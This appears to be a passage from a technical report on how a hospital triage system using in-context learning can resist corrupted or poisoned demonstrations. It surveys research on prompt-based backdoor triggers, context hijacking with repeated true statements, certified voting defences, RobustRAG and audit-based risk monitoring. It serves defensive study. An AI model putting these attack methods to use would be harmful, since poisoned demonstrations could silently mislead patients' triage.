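*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that replacing a single example in the prompt can make a simplified transformer output any number. The transformer has one layer, omits the usual softmax step, and is trained to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt. It in effect takes one step of gradient descent, which adds up contributions from all the examples and cannot discard an outlier. In experiments, small GPT-2-style transformers were also vulnerable. Training them on altered prompts made them more robust, even against attacks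 that changed more examples than were changed in training.

The result doesn't carry over directly to triage. The proof allows labels to be numbers of any size, so one example can outweigh all the others, but a triage label has to be one of a few classes. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random initialization, so a hospital can't assume that testing one model against attacks will tell it much about another.

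An attacker can also mislead a model with correctly labelled examples, which a check for labelling errors would not catch. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses examples that are correct but close to the boundary between two classes, on the opposite side from the question. In one test, repeating a true statement that a tennis player was bad at basketball made GPT-2 models name basketball as the player's best sport. This took two repetitions for the 12-layer model, eight for the 24-layer model and eleven for the 36-layer model.

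Li and colleagues prove for linear transformers that deeper models resist such examples better. They compare models trained at different depths, whereas early exit stops one trained model partway, so their result doesn't contradict the evidence for early exit. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also finds that robustness grows with capacity, in theory for linear models and as a general trend across 21 pretrained models. But Gao and Gao found that larger Qwen3 models followed swapped labels more readily, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a bigger model protects it.

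Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, derive a bound for backdoor attacks, in which poisoned demonstrations teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. They assume that the model learns two concepts from the prompt, the real task and the attack, and combines them according to how well each fits the demonstrations. If r is the weight of the task concept divided by the weight of the attack concept, then

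probability that the attack succeeds ≤ 1 / (r + 1).

The bound is 50% when r = 1 and 10% when r = 9. Adding clean examples should raise r. Ren and colleagues' defence adds clean examples that resemble the existing demonstrations or that the model answers correctly with high confidence, and it outperformed earlier defences by 26 percentage points on average.

A hospital can't use this bound as a guarantee, because nobody can observe r directly and the proof assumes that each concept determines the answer with certainty and that the concepts' weights don't depend on the question. A certificate based on voting works better against an attacker who can alter a limited number of demonstrations, because it applies to the individual answer. The hospital can also restrict who may add or edit demonstrations and keep a record of every change.

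### A monitoring routine

The main way to check the guarantee is to regularly audit randomly chosen prompts. For each prompt, an expert supplies the right answer and checks the demonstrations, and the hospital runs the model again without the demonstrations. The audit gives current estimates of the excess loss and the share of demonstrations that are corrupted, and reveals any new kinds of error. The prompts have to be chosen at random because those that lead to complaints or obvious mistakes are not representative.

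The betting game used for calibration can also raise an alarm. This time the gambler bets that the risk is above the tolerance, and each audited prompt multiplies the money by

1 + 0.5 · (ℓ′ − ε′),

where ℓ′ and ε′ are the rescaled loss and tolerance. If the true risk stays within ε, the chance that the gambler ever turns one unit into 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital looks at the total. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) develops this kind of test for data that change over time, and uses it to mark individual thresholds as unreliable.

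A long run of good results leaves the gambler with little money, which delays the alarm if something later goes wrong, so the hospital should start a new game each quarter. With four games a year, an alarm at 80 units keeps the chance of a false alarm within 5% for the whole year. Suppose that at the start of a quarter the demonstrations begin to spoil 20% of answers and correct 5%, which is a risk of 0.15. The alarm would typically sound after about 245 audited prompts, or 19 a week for a quarter. If the risk rose only to 0.08, with 13% spoiled and 5% corrected, it would take about 2,000 prompts. An audit of 19 prompts a week can therefore catch a serious failure within months, but may miss a small one entirely.

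Some monitoring methods raise an alarm when the risk rises above its level at calibration. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does this with a lower limit on the average risk so far, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also measures performance against normal conditions. The hospital should set its alarm threshold at ε, since an increase from −0.02 to 0.03 doesn't break its promise. It may still want to know about such an increase, which could be the start of a larger one.

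The hospital can track two other signals without reference answers. The first is the share of answers that differ from the zero-shot answer, which it can measure by running the model without demonstrations on a random sample. If that share is at most ε, the risk can't exceed ε.

The second signal is the fallback rate, which takes no extra effort to record but is weak. At the rates in Wynn and colleagues' question-answering test, an increase in misleading passages from 5% to 50% would raise the overall fallback rate only from about 1.0% to 2.0%. The rate can also change for harmless reasons, such as an unfamiliar type of patient. If misleading demonstrations make the model more confident, the fallback rate could fall while the harm grows.

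| What the hospital finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The fallback rate or the share of changed answers moves sharply | Audit a larger random sample |
| The corrupted share rises, but the kinds of error are the same | Continue if the threshold passed in both groups; otherwise compare the share with π* |
| A new kind of error appears in the demonstrations | Simulate it, add it as a group and recalibrate |
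| The betting alarm sounds | Switch to zero-shot answers, look for the cause and recalibrate on new prompts |
| Someone seems to have planted errors | Switch to zero-shot answers, remove the demonstrations and review who can edit them |

The hospital can switch to zero-shot answers at short notice, because they need no calibration.

Each recalibration has some chance of choosing a threshold that lets the risk exceed the tolerance. With δ = 0.05 and four recalibrations a year, the chance of this happening at least once could be as high as 20%. A hospital that wants to keep this chance to 5% for the year has to use δ = 0.0125 each time, which takes more calibration prompts.

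## Working out how many demonstrations are needed

Adding more demonstrations helps to outweigh wrong labels when the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out. It helps much less when an attacker chooses the errors, because the attacker can make them all push the model's predictions in the same direction.

### The cost of random errors

Suppose a task has two classes, and each correctly labelled demonstration points to the right answer with probability ½ + γ. If each label is flipped with probability η, independently of everything else, that probability becomes

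(1 − η)(½ + γ) + η(½ − γ) = ½ + γ(1 − 2η).

The flips shrink a demonstration's advantage over a coin toss from γ to γ(1 − 2η). Averaging over N demonstrations reduces chance variation in proportion to 1/√N, so an advantage half as large takes four times as many demonstrations to detect. The number needed therefore grows by a factor of about

1 / (1 − 2η)².

For example, if each demonstration is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 15 is right about 95% of the time. With η = 0.2, each demonstration is right only 62% of the time, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 45 demonstrations, three times as many. This is close to the factor of 2.8 given by the formula.

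| Label-flip rate η | Demonstrations needed, compared with clean labels | Clean demonstrations that 32 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 20 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 12 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 5 |
| 40% | 25 times | 1 |

At 50% the labels carry no information, so no number of demonstrations is enough. Above 50%, adding more makes the wrong answer more likely.

As with wrong reference answers, 1 − 2η becomes 1 − ηK/(K − 1) when errors are spread evenly over K classes. In a four-class task with η = 0.3, this reduces the multiplier from 6.3 to 2.8. If all the errors fall in the same wrong class, the right class's margin over it is again only 1 − 2η, so having more classes no longer helps.

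### Where language models depart from the formula

The formula describes a learner that has no prior and gives every demonstration equal weight. A language model that can already do the task may need no demonstrations, and a few random errors may not change its answers. Demonstrations more similar to the question can also carry more weight. In the formula Bodner fitted to Jev's answers, a demonstration with similarity 0.8 to the question has about a quarter of the weight of one with similarity 0.9. A prompt with 20 demonstrations may therefore depend mostly on three or four of them, so errors have little chance to cancel out.

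Adding demonstrations may also stop helping sooner than the formula suggests. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the multiplier is 4, so a simple learner should still gain from having more than eight demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues found that their models' gains mostly levelled off at about eight.

An ideal learner also relies less on its examples when they are noisier, but a pretrained transformer's weights are fixed and may suit the noise level of its training data. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* studies this problem in a simplified transformer that predicts numbers from examples. The proposed remedy is to change the attention temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the model concentrates on particular parts of the prompt. When inputs and tasks vary equally in all d directions, the formula for the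 best temperature simplifies to a constant times

1 + (d + σ²)/l,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and l is the number of examples, including the question. Noisier labels call for a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly, and the noise matters less as the prompt gets longer. Adjusting the temperature also improved question answering with noisy demonstrations in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Users of closed models usually can't change this setting.

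The multiplier is therefore best used as a rough guide to how much cleaning a pool would help. If the errors are random, reducing η from 30% to 10% helps about as much as collecting four times as many labels.

### A vote that a few altered demonstrations cannot change

A voting certificate protects against chosen errors by limiting how many votes each demonstration can affect.

1. Assign the demonstrations to fixed groups, using something an attacker cannot change, such as their position in a locked list.
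2. Ask the model the question once per group, with only that group's demonstrations in the prompt.
3. Give the answer with the most votes.

Each demonstration belongs to one group, so k altered demonstrations can change at most k votes. Each changed vote can move from the leading answer to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by two. The result therefore cannot change if the lead is more than 2k.

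Suppose a hospital divides 32 demonstrations into eight groups of four, and the groups vote 7 to 1 for "routine", a lead of 6. The answer is safe for k = 2 because two changed votes would still leave it ahead by 5 to 3. Three changed votes could produce a 4 to 4 tie.

The hospital doesn't need to know whether anyone has already altered the demonstrations. If at most two of the 32 are corrupted, the clean set would have given the same answer, because it differs from the current set in at most two places. The certificate requires repeatable answers, so each group's answer should be the model's most probable label rather than a randomly sampled one. The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, since seven groups can agree on a wrong answer.

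The idea comes from work on poisoned training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's method of training separate models on disjoint parts of a dataset and taking a majority vote. With in-context learning, the same approach needs only separate prompts instead of separately trained models.

### The minimum number of demonstrations

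To withstand k alterations, the vote needs a lead of at least 2k + 1, and so at least 2k + 1 groups. With s demonstrations in each group, the total must be at least

N ≥ s(2k + 1).

This minimum is enough only if all the groups agree. The table also shows how many demonstrations are needed if a quarter of the groups vote for the rival answer.

| Group size s | Alterations k | Minimum if all groups agree | Needed if a quarter disagree |
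|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 48 |
| 8 | 2 | 40 | 96 |

Small groups allow more votes, but a model may learn the task badly from them. In Liu's experiments, prompts in which every demonstration had the same label could reduce a model's accuracy on the missing class to zero. Including every class in each group is therefore sensible, and requires s ≥ K. A four-class triage task then needs at least 20 demonstrations to withstand two alterations.

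The minimum also implies that k/N must be below 1/(2s). With groups of four, no certificate can cover an attacker who alters an eighth of the demonstrations, however many there are. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) has the same trade-off in a more general theory of learning. Its method divides the data into a number of groups proportional to the number of examples the attacker may corrupt. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, collecting more data therefore increases the number of groups but not their size.

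Random labelling errors can also exceed the limit. If 5% of labels are wrong, a set of 32 demonstrations has about a 21% chance of containing more than two wrong labels. At 10%, the chance is about 63%. A hospital that expects ordinary labelling mistakes as well as an attack has to allow for both when it chooses k.

### The accuracy lost to small groups

The best evidence on how much splitting a prompt reduces performance comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, generates an answer from each group and combines the answers.

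The main attacker they consider can insert passages, pushing the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, but cannot edit the others. The votes from the remaining honest passages don't change, so inserting k′ passages can add at most k′ votes to a rival answer. The correct answer therefore still wins if it leads by more than k′ among those honest votes. The stricter 2k rule applies to wrong labels in a fixed set of demonstrations, because each wrong label can remove a correct vote and add a wrong one.

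Voting doesn't work well for free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two alternatives. One counts the keywords in the separate answers, drops the rare ones and asks the model to answer from the rest. The other adds up the groups' probabilities for each possible next token. Since a probability is never above 1, k′ corrupted groups can add at most k′ to any token's total. For long answers, if the top two tokens' totals are too close, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have produced without any passages. This is similar to Wynn and colleagues' zero-shot fallback, applied one token at a time.

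The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages, each in its own group. The multiple-choice row uses voting and the others use keywords. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly no matter what one inserted passage contains. The biography row shows quality scores out of 100 instead of accuracy.

| Task | No passages | All ten in one prompt | Separate groups | Certified |
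|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Splitting the prompt barely reduced accuracy on the question-answering tasks. With only 100 questions per dataset, differences of one to three points could be chance. The largest loss was with Mistral-7B, whose accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 69% to 62% with the token-by-token method. Grouping the passages in threes removed that loss but weakened the certificate. When five of the ten passages were corrupted, certified accuracy was zero, as expected.

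Triage is closest to the multiple-choice task. These results probably understate how much accuracy a hospital would lose by splitting its demonstrations, because a passage can contain the whole answer to a factual question while a demonstration shows only one case from one class. The hospital should compare one prompt of 32 demonstrations with eight prompts of four on its own data before choosing a group size.

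The extra computation is moderate. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary prompt. If the instruction has 50 tokens and the question and each demonstration have 100, one prompt with 32 demonstrations has 3,350 tokens. Splitting the demonstrations into eight prompts of four brings the total to 4,400 tokens, which is 31% more. The method also works with closed models, because it uses only their answers.

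*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) criticises earlier systems for losing accuracy and ignoring the search engine's ranking of documents. It samples documents according to their reliability, and its guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. A hospital could similarly give more weight to demonstrations that a physician has checked, as long as an attacker can't change the record of who checked them.

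Certificates describe the worst case, and real attacks often achieve less. Xiang and colleagues tried two known attacks, which made undefended models give the attacker's chosen answer in up to 100% of cases, but in at most 15% with RobustRAG. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for poisoned training data. An attack that altered 10% of the data succeeded in 9 to 47% of cases against a single model, but in at most 3% against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. Alterations that widespread would probably reach all 20 parts, which is more than a voting certificate can cover. The hospital may therefore get some protection beyond k, but it can't guarantee it.

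The simple switch for closed models can also use the lead as its score. The hospital would then give the voted answer when the lead is at least a calibrated λ, and the zero-shot answer otherwise. This would keep the usual guarantee on average excess loss and also certify any individual answer whose lead is at least λ + 2k, because k alterations could not trigger the fallback. With λ = 2 and k = 2, the 7-to-1 vote just qualifies, with a lead of 6.

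### Measured risk for each number of examples

In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) calculate an upper limit on a system's risk for each number of retrieved examples. They use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound in reverse, finding the lowest limit that the calibration data can support at δ = 0.1 rather than testing whether the risk is below a chosen tolerance.

The task in the table is writing email subject lines. The loss is 1 minus a score for how much the model's subject line overlaps with the real one, so lower numbers are better.

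| Retrieved examples | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.829 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.795 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.793 | 0.772 |

For the two stronger models, the first example lowers the bound by nearly 0.07, but the fifth has almost no effect. Llama-2-7B gets slightly worse with one example and is still improving with the fifth. The right number evidently depends on the model, even for the same task and search program.

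These bounds limit absolute risk, so a smaller bound with five examples than with none doesn't prove that the true risk fell. Each bound also has its own 10% chance of failure, so a user who picks the best of several needs to correct for multiple tests. Because the examples were not deliberately corrupted, the table shows how the benefit of good examples levels off, not how many are needed to overcome bad ones.

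Kang and colleagues also prove, for a one-layer transformer, that retrieval probably lowers the bound. With a very large collection of documents, part of the allowed failure probability is 25/(16N), which falls below 10% at N = 16. However, the theorem's conditions seem impossible to meet together. It requires N > 2/d⁺, where d⁺ is a lower limit on the attention weight of every example that matches the question. The proof also relies on at least half of the examples matching. Since attention weights add up to 1, d⁺ can then be at most 2/N, so the condition fails. The measured bounds don't depend on this theorem and are more useful for choosing N.

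### The scaling laws in *Bigger Is Safer*

*Bigger Is Safer* gives a formula for the number of extra demonstrations needed under attack. Like Anwar and colleagues' proof, it uses a simplified transformer with one layer and linear attention (no softmax step). The model learns to predict a number from N examples of a linear relationship with d coefficients. In theory, the trained model does the same as ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while keeping the coefficients small.

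The adversary changes the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ, but the examples in each prompt still follow that prompt's true relationship, apart from ordinary noise. So the theory covers unfamiliar tasks, not corrupted demonstrations. Its main result is that the worst-case risk is at most

normal risk + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

where m is the size of each attention head, used as a measure of the model's capacity, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. The paper draws two conclusions from this. The largest shift a model can tolerate grows as √m, and the number of extra demonstrations needed to maintain performance grows as ρ².

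The bound doesn't support the claim that the number of demonstrations needed grows as the square of the shift ρ. The term with √(d/m) doesn't shrink as N grows, so if it alone uses up the tolerated increase in risk, no number of demonstrations is enough. If that term is negligible, keeping ρ²/√N constant requires N to grow as ρ⁴, so doubling the shift would take 16 times as many demonstrations. The paper gives no proof of the ρ² rule. A term of the form ρ/√N would produce it, and a variance estimate in the appendix could lead to such a term, but the theorem has ρ²/√N.

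The claim about capacity has a similar problem. The ρ²/√N term doesn't shrink as m grows, so for a fixed N the tolerated shift can't keep growing as √m.

There are also gaps in the proof of the bound itself. The appendix starts from an upper limit with an adjustable number t, which has to be positive:

normal risk + t · ρ + ψ(t)/t, with ψ(t) ≤ t²v/2.

Here v measures how much the loss varies. Substituting the second formula into the first gives an added risk of t(ρ + v/2), which a small enough t makes arbitrarily small. This would mean the adversary could do no harm, so at least one of the formulas must be wrong. The next line of the proof still contains the term ρ²/(2√N), without a derivation. The factor √(d/m) is also assumed without derivation. Neither the limit in the lemma cited for it nor the formula for ridge regression contains m.

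The authors checked their results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. But they entered the starting inequality and the limit on variation as axioms, so the computer checked only what follows from them. The check therefore doesn't support the part of the argument that seems to be wrong.

The simulations support the scaling laws better than the proof does. With head sizes from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. The number of extra examples grew approximately as ρ², and more slowly for larger models. An upper bound can overstate the number of examples needed, so ρ² growth may be right for these simulated tasks even though it doesn't follow from the theorem.

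The numbers are much less certain. At ρ = 1, the fitted curve implies roughly 970 extra examples for m = 32, apart from a constant, while a table of illustrative recommendations in the same paper gives 51 for m = 34. The two calculations may use different risk targets, but a user couldn't choose N from either.

### Flipped labels in 21 language models

*Bigger Is Safer* also tests corrupted demonstrations directly, in 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The main task was to classify text as safe or unsafe after seeing four or eight demonstrations, some with flipped labels. The "safe radius" is the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three runs. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions.

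| Model size (parameters) | Safe radius, N = 4 | Safe radius, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Doubling the number of demonstrations helped the two smaller models but not the two larger ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the radius fell from 0.57 to 0.47. The experiment therefore gives no consistent evidence that more demonstrations make a model safer.

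Several of these radii can't be right as described. The paper gives the range of flip rates tested as 0 to 0.5, so an average radius can't be 0.60. Either the tests went beyond that range or some values are extrapolations, and the paper doesn't explain which. The measure is also coarse with four demonstrations, because the only possible flip rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

A radius of 0.60 would be odd even if it were correct. In a two-class task with 60% of labels flipped, the demonstrations favour the wrong rule. A model that still scores above 70% must be relying mainly on what it learned in training about safe and unsafe text. Yet the authors chose this task because they believed it required learning from the demonstrations.

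The evidence that bigger models are safer is mixed too. Models that did badly with clean labels had radii near zero, as expected, since they start close to or below the 70% cut-off. Among the others, Pythia's radius fell from 0.31 at 1.4 billion parameters to 0.22 at 6.9 billion, and Cerebras-GPT's fell from 0.30 at 590 million to 0.20 at 1.3 billion. The paper reports an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.999) between size and radius for the three smallest Qwen models at N = 4, but the radii in its table give an R² of about 0.77.

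### When the attack is on the question

An attacker may alter the question instead of the demonstrations, for example by rewording a patient's message. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies how many clean demonstrations a model needs in this case. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from one of two overlapping bell-shaped groups, and the attacker can move the question's input by a limited distance.

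One demonstration is enough to get within a fixed distance of the best possible error rate on unaltered questions. Getting equally close to the best possible error rate under attack takes a number of demonstrations that grows as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. If d rises from 100 to 10,000, the number of demonstrations needed rises about tenfold. The result gives only the rate of growth, so a task with 100 input dimensions doesn't necessarily need ten demonstrations.

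Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer can approach the best possible error rate under attack if its training included altered questions. With ordinary training, it generally falls short of that rate even with unlimited demonstrations and training tasks. In a test on Caltech-256, a set of labelled photographs, training on altered questions raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 78.0% to 74.6%.

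This result does not cover wrong labels, because the analysis assumes every demonstration is clean. It would still give a hospital worried about altered patient messages a reason to ask how the model was trained before collecting more examples.

### Choosing N for a calibrated system

The results in this table can't be combined into one formula for N, because they allow different kinds of error and promise different things.

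| Result | What can go wrong | What it establishes | How N matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier | Random, independent label flips | A rule of thumb for a simple learner | Grows as 1/(1 − 2η)² |
| Voting certificate | Any change to at most k demonstrations | One answer can't change | At least s(2k + 1) |
| Kang and colleagues' measured bounds | Whatever errors the calibration prompts contain | A limit on average loss, with probability 1 − δ | Measured separately for each N |
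| *Bigger Is Safer* | A shift in the tasks, with honest examples | A claimed limit on worst-case risk for linear attention | Claimed to grow as ρ²; the stated bound suggests ρ⁴ at best |
| Kumano | A limited change to the question, with clean demonstrations | Near-optimal accuracy for linear transformers on simulated tasks | Grows as √d |
| Wynn and colleagues' early exit | Whatever errors the calibration prompts contain | A limit on average excess loss, with probability 1 − δ | Any N, if calibration and use match |

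The early-exit guarantee holds for any number of demonstrations per prompt, N, because the calibration losses include the effect of N. A system with one demonstration per prompt can have the same ε and δ as a system with 40. But N, like any other feature of the prompts, must follow the same distribution in calibration and in use.

The number of demonstrations, N, affects how useful the calibrated system is. With too few, the model may do no better than zero-shot, so the guarantee holds but the demonstrations bring no benefit. With more, correct labels can help more, but consistently wrong ones can also do more harm, and a prompt is more likely to contain at least one error. The calibrated threshold may then send more prompts to the zero-shot fallback, which loses some of the benefit.

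The hospital can use the calibration data to choose the number of demonstrations. Kang and colleagues treat the number of examples as a setting to test, and the same approach works for early exit. The hospital could try 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations with 25 thresholds each, and correct for 100 tests. It has to run the model separately for each number of demonstrations, but it can reuse the same questions and reference answers. It can then use the most accurate combination that passes.
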